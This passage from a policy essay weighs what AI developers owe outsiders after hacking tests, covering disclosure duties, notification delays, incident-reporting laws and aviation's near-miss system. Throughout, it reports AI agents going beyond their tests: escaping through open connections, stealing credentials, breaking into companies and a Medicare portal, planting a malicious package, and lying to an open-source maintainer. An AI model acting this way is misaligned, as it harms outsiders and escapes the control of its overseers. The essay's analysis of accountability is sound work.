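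OpenAI's announcement on July 21 shows how well disclosure can work. Two days later, Anthropic began its own review and stopped all its hacking tests, and by July 24 it had identified three incidents, one involving Mythos 5. AISI was testing the same model that week, and its agents' unsanctioned actions began on July 25. A warning on July 24 to everyone testing Mythos 5 could have reached AISI just in time. It might not have helped, since AISI hadn't closed its connection after OpenAI's announcement, but a warning about the model it was testing would have been harder to overlook.

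On a risk-based account, a tester that skipped the check on its connection failed in a duty to the clinic's owner, so it should tell her. Telling a regulator doesn't replace telling the owner, just as a drunk driver who confesses to the police hasn't apologised to the pedestrian she nearly hit. If the tester took every reasonable precaution, it has no breach to acknowledge. McCarthy's view may require some acknowledgement even then, because he thinks a justified risk still infringes a right. Similarly, you would expect a neighbour who took your medicine in an emergency to leave a note, even though taking it was justified.

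People who think consent matters have reason to want disclosure before the next test as well as after the last one. Once the clinic's owner knows about the tests, she can update her software, disconnect her server for a day or ask the tester to keep its agents away. Academics who scan the whole internet for research already do something like this. They commonly explain their scans on a web page at the address they scan from, and leave out anyone who asks.

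Compensation requires more detail. To make a claim, an outsider needs to know who was responsible, what the agent did and when. The tester must also keep its own records and give notice early, because many organisations delete their logs after a few weeks or months.

### Outsiders, regulators and the public

When an agent enters an outsider's system, the outsider needs a private, specific message as soon as possible. OpenAI's agents had collected passwords and keys from Hugging Face, which anyone who found them could have used until Hugging Face replaced them. On July 20 OpenAI discovered some of these credentials in the storage account its agents had borrowed, and contacted Hugging Face the same day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Comparing their findings also helped the two companies realize they were investigating the same attack.

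If a company hasn't noticed that an AI test broke into its systems, it can't notify regulators or the people whose data was taken until the tester tells it. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* points out that British and European data-protection law would typically require a company to notify regulators after losing data in this way. The company normally has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the breach, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

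A regulator can receive details that would be dangerous to publish, such as an unrepaired flaw. It can also require testers to count incidents in the same way, since AISI and Anthropic counted them differently. On the domination account, notice to the regulator is the most important kind, provided that the regulator is accountable to outsiders and can stop the next test.

A public report can reach people nobody can identify, and it lets them judge whether the tester deserves their trust. But it is a poor substitute for a direct message, because outsiders such as dental clinics rarely read AI companies' blogs.

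Testers should usually tell the outsiders they can identify before they tell the public. AISI told GitHub before it published. Anthropic published while it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations involved. That seems defensible because Anthropic named none of them, so publishing didn't expose the one it hadn't reached, and because waiting would have delayed a warning to other testers.

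### When the news is the first harm

The clinic's owner loses nothing if she never hears about the test, but if the tester tells her, she may lie awake or pay somebody to search her logs. Disclosure would then be the first thing to make her worse off, and it seems perverse for a duty to outsiders to require a tester to harm them.

British doctors face a similar question when a nurse notices the wrong drug just before a patient takes it. Their regulator expects them to be open about mistakes that cause harm, but lets them use their judgement about whether to tell patients about near misses. Hearing about a near miss could distress a patient for no benefit, while hiding it could damage the patient's trust.

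One reply is that the careless tester is to blame for the owner's distress, because without the carelessness there would have been no bad news. This is a good reason for the tester to pay for the search of the owner's logs, but it doesn't show that the tester should tell her, since keeping quiet would still spare her the distress.

A better reply is that the tester shouldn't decide what she is better off not knowing. Testers have their own reasons to keep quiet, including fear of lawsuits and embarrassment, and can easily mistake these for concern about her feelings. She may also find out anyway and resent the delay, as the Australian government did.

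The tester can also reduce the distress. Some of it will come from overestimating the danger, as the terror of Maheshwari's pedestrian did, so the tester should explain in the message how large the risk was and whether it is over. The tester should also give the times of the test and the internet addresses the agents used. With those addresses, recipients can search a log in minutes rather than the days it can take to look for anything suspicious.

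Even so, the objection has some force when the risk is tiny and the number of people is large. Suppose the tester in the invented test writes to all one million organisations, and one in ten spends an hour of staff time worth $50 on the letter. That costs outsiders $5 million, or 250 times the expected loss from the test. A public notice that anyone can check against their own logs avoids most of this cost and lets each owner decide whether to look.

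The objection is much weaker for the company that shared the fictional target's name. The company faced a large risk, the tester can identify it, and it can protect itself by asking the tester to use another name. Most people would want to know that someone had put them in serious danger without their knowledge, especially if that person could do it again.

### Nine thousand scans and 15 systems

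Two of Anthropic's incidents, the scan of roughly 9,000 targets and the malicious package on PyPI, show how much the accounts differ. Across the two incidents, the models broke into two companies, ran code on 14 other systems, and scanned thousands of targets that they then left alone.

| Reason to disclose | The two companies | The other 14 systems | The other scanned targets | Everyone else within reach |
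|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing further harm (outcome-based) | Tell | Tell if it helps them | Tell those with a known weakness | Warn other testers |
| Acknowledging a wrong (risk-based) | Tell | Little to acknowledge | Tell | Public notice |
| Letting people refuse or protect themselves (consent) | Tell | Useful but not essential | Tell | Public notice before the next test |
| Making claims possible (compensation) | Tell | Tell if the package cost them anything | Tell if the scan cost them anything | No need |

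Everybody should agree about the two companies, since even Hurd could accept that a company with stolen credentials has suffered harm. Anthropic owes less of an apology to the security firms that probably ran the other 14 systems, because they were looking for malicious code, but they might still like to know where the package came from.

Whether to tell the scanned targets is a harder question. On an expected-outcome view, the answer depends on what the scan found. The scanning model got into one company partly by reading credentials from an exposed debugging page. Suppose that 50 other targets have the same weakness, and that each has a one in ten chance of losing $200,000 to criminals unless somebody warns it. If each notice takes $50 of somebody's time, telling those 50 costs $2,500 and prevents an expected loss of up to $1 million. Telling the remaining 8,950 or so costs almost $450,000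 and prevents no loss.

Someone who holds a risk-based account would tell everyone whose system the agent examined, because the agent had orders to attack and the tester had never checked whether it could reach those systems. A consent theorist would also want to tell them all, so that they could ask the tester to leave them alone. Hurd would tell none of them, except to prevent a future harm.

The tester can disclose the scan without writing 9,000 careful letters. It can send a short automatic message to the contact registered for each internet address, and publish the times and source addresses of the scan. Some addresses will belong to hosting companies, which can pass the message on to their customers. This takes the tester very little effort, and most recipients can ignore the message.

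Anthropic notified the companies and told PyPI about the package, with technical details to help it investigate. In September Anthropic said it had notified "all affected parties" in its four incidents. If "affected" means only the organisations its models broke into, this notification would satisfy Hurd, but not someone who thinks the scanned targets had a right to a check on the connection.

### How long outsiders waited

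The time from discovery to notice matters because it shows how promptly a tester came forward. The time from the agent's action to the notice also matters, because the outsider had no chance to protect itself during that period.

| Outsider | Agents acted | Tester found out | Tester gave notice | From discovery | From the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Main attack from July 11 | July 20 | July 20 | Same day | About 9 days |
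| Anthropic's first three organisations | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 27, reaching two | 3 days | Up to nearly 4 months |
| GitHub users in AISI's tests | July 25–28 | July 28 | Date not given | Unknown | Unknown |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | At least 29 days | 83 days |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* measures the delay from the attack to OpenAI's confirmation of its role, roughly ten days later. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It didn't yet know that its agents were responsible.

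AISI told GitHub before publishing its report and worked with it to notify the users whom the agents had contacted, but the report does not give the dates. The dates would let others judge how long the maintainer went on believing that the invented people were real.

Anthropic did well by the first measure and badly by the second. Its January incident, which became known only in August, shows the problem more clearly. If the duty to disclose starts only when a tester discovers an incident, a tester can avoid disclosing anything by never checking the logs. A duty to tell outsiders must therefore include a duty to review the logs soon after each test.

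The Medicare breach is the worst case for promptness. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is weak because the agent had got in without a password or private account, and the flaw was still there. OpenAI knew about this flaw in a government server for at least 29 days while the government did not. A two-sentence warning in August would have been more useful than the five-paragraph message OpenAI sent in September.

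OpenAI also chose a poor way to deliver the news. Information Age reports that OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. The government is responsible for some of that delay, but a tester who has broken into a health agency should find someone there who can act and make sure that person understands.

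### What the law requires

Most of the relevant laws concern disasters, so they cover few near misses. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Status | Deadline | Would a harmless test count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Rarely |
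| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Without undue delay | Unlikely, and its reach is disputed |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | 15 days | No, if it is "structured testing" |
| US AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed bill | 7 days | Some near misses would |

SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. CalMatters (2025) reports that breaking the law can cost up to $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers chose this narrow scope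 deliberately. A California Legislature analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

One category doesn't require harm. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises it as deceptive behaviour that increases catastrophic risks. The deception has to be aimed at the developer's own controls, and it doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out. The OpenAI agents' escape might qualify, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, but someone would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Lying to an open-source maintainer clearly falls outside this category.

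New York's law is similar. The version its legislature passed in 2025 would have covered some events that only showed an increased risk of serious harm, including a critical failure of a developer's controls. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the law into line with California's. The main difference for testers is the reporting deadline, which the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours. According to IRMI, reports must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, which would cover a developer's own tests. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they can't sue under the Act.

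The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm, such as death, serious damage to property or an infringement of fundamental rights. Copying people's private data might count as such an infringement, but merely putting their data at risk would not.

It is also unclear whether the Act applies to these tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about its reach. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". AISI's tests, which deliberately left the connection open, look more like real-world testing than Anthropic's, which were supposed to stay in a simulation. But the Act defines such testing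 as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and no developer intends to sell a model for attacking outsiders. Whether a model is on the market also matters, because OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 but never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The Commission is acting as if the Act applies. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) says formal investigations could open this month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

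The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, might not have required a report of the Hugging Face breach, the incident that inspired it. Two members introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted to the breach. It would make companies report loss of control to the Department of Homeland Security, but only if this happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others.

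A court could read the exemption more narrowly. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and an environment with an unnoticed internet connection is hardly controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could say the phrase covers any planned evaluation. A simple fix would be to end the exemption when an agent reaches an outsider's system.

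The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another House bill, comes much closer to covering near misses. It would require developers to report a serious danger that was averted only by luck or "the conduct of a third party". The maintainer who refused code from AISI's agent fits that description, though the danger would also have to threaten national security or public safety. Because the duty falls on developers, any report would have to come from Anthropic, not AISI. The bill exempts some behaviour that testers deliberately elicit, but only if it is no evidence of how the model would behave in deployment.

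Both bills were still proposals in late November (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Broadband Breakfast reports that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new incident-reporting duties, although one of its sponsors now proposes to keep state laws that protect people better.

The clinic's owner would not hear about the test through any of these reporting duties, because the reports go to government offices and both federal bills exempt them from freedom of information requests. A tester can therefore obey every law in the table without telling any of the people it endangered.

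### How aviation reports near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the approach in the same way. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, passes on urgent warnings and publishes the reports in a database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can impose penalties, generally can't use a report against the person who sent it. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record.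 These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

A similar system for AI tests could collect the cases most obviously missing from the public record. An engineer who finds that an attack agent had an open connection for a week but never used it has no damage to report and no victim to notify. Other testers could still learn from the incident, especially if they use the same contractor. The engineer is more likely to report it if doing so can't lead to a lawsuit or dismissal.

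The AI Incident Reporting Act would borrow part of this idea by barring the use of a developer's report as evidence against that developer. This might ease Ramakrishnan's worry that companies will avoid looking for dangers that could later count against them. But the bill protects companies, while NASA's system mainly protects individuals. Removing names would also give less protection, because there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess which one sent a report.

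The bill would let an outsider sue if they had independent evidence of what happened, but that is little help to someone who never noticed the intrusion. So a developer should get this protection only if it also tells the outsiders whose systems its agents entered. An open connection that no agent used could stay confidential.

Aviation is a less useful guide to what testers owe the people they expose. NASA's system is meant to prevent future crashes, so it doesn't require anyone to notify the passengers on a plane that nearly hit a mountain. If the crew was careless, those passengers have at least as strong a claim to be told as the clinic's owner does, and the airline could easily write to them because it already has their addresses.
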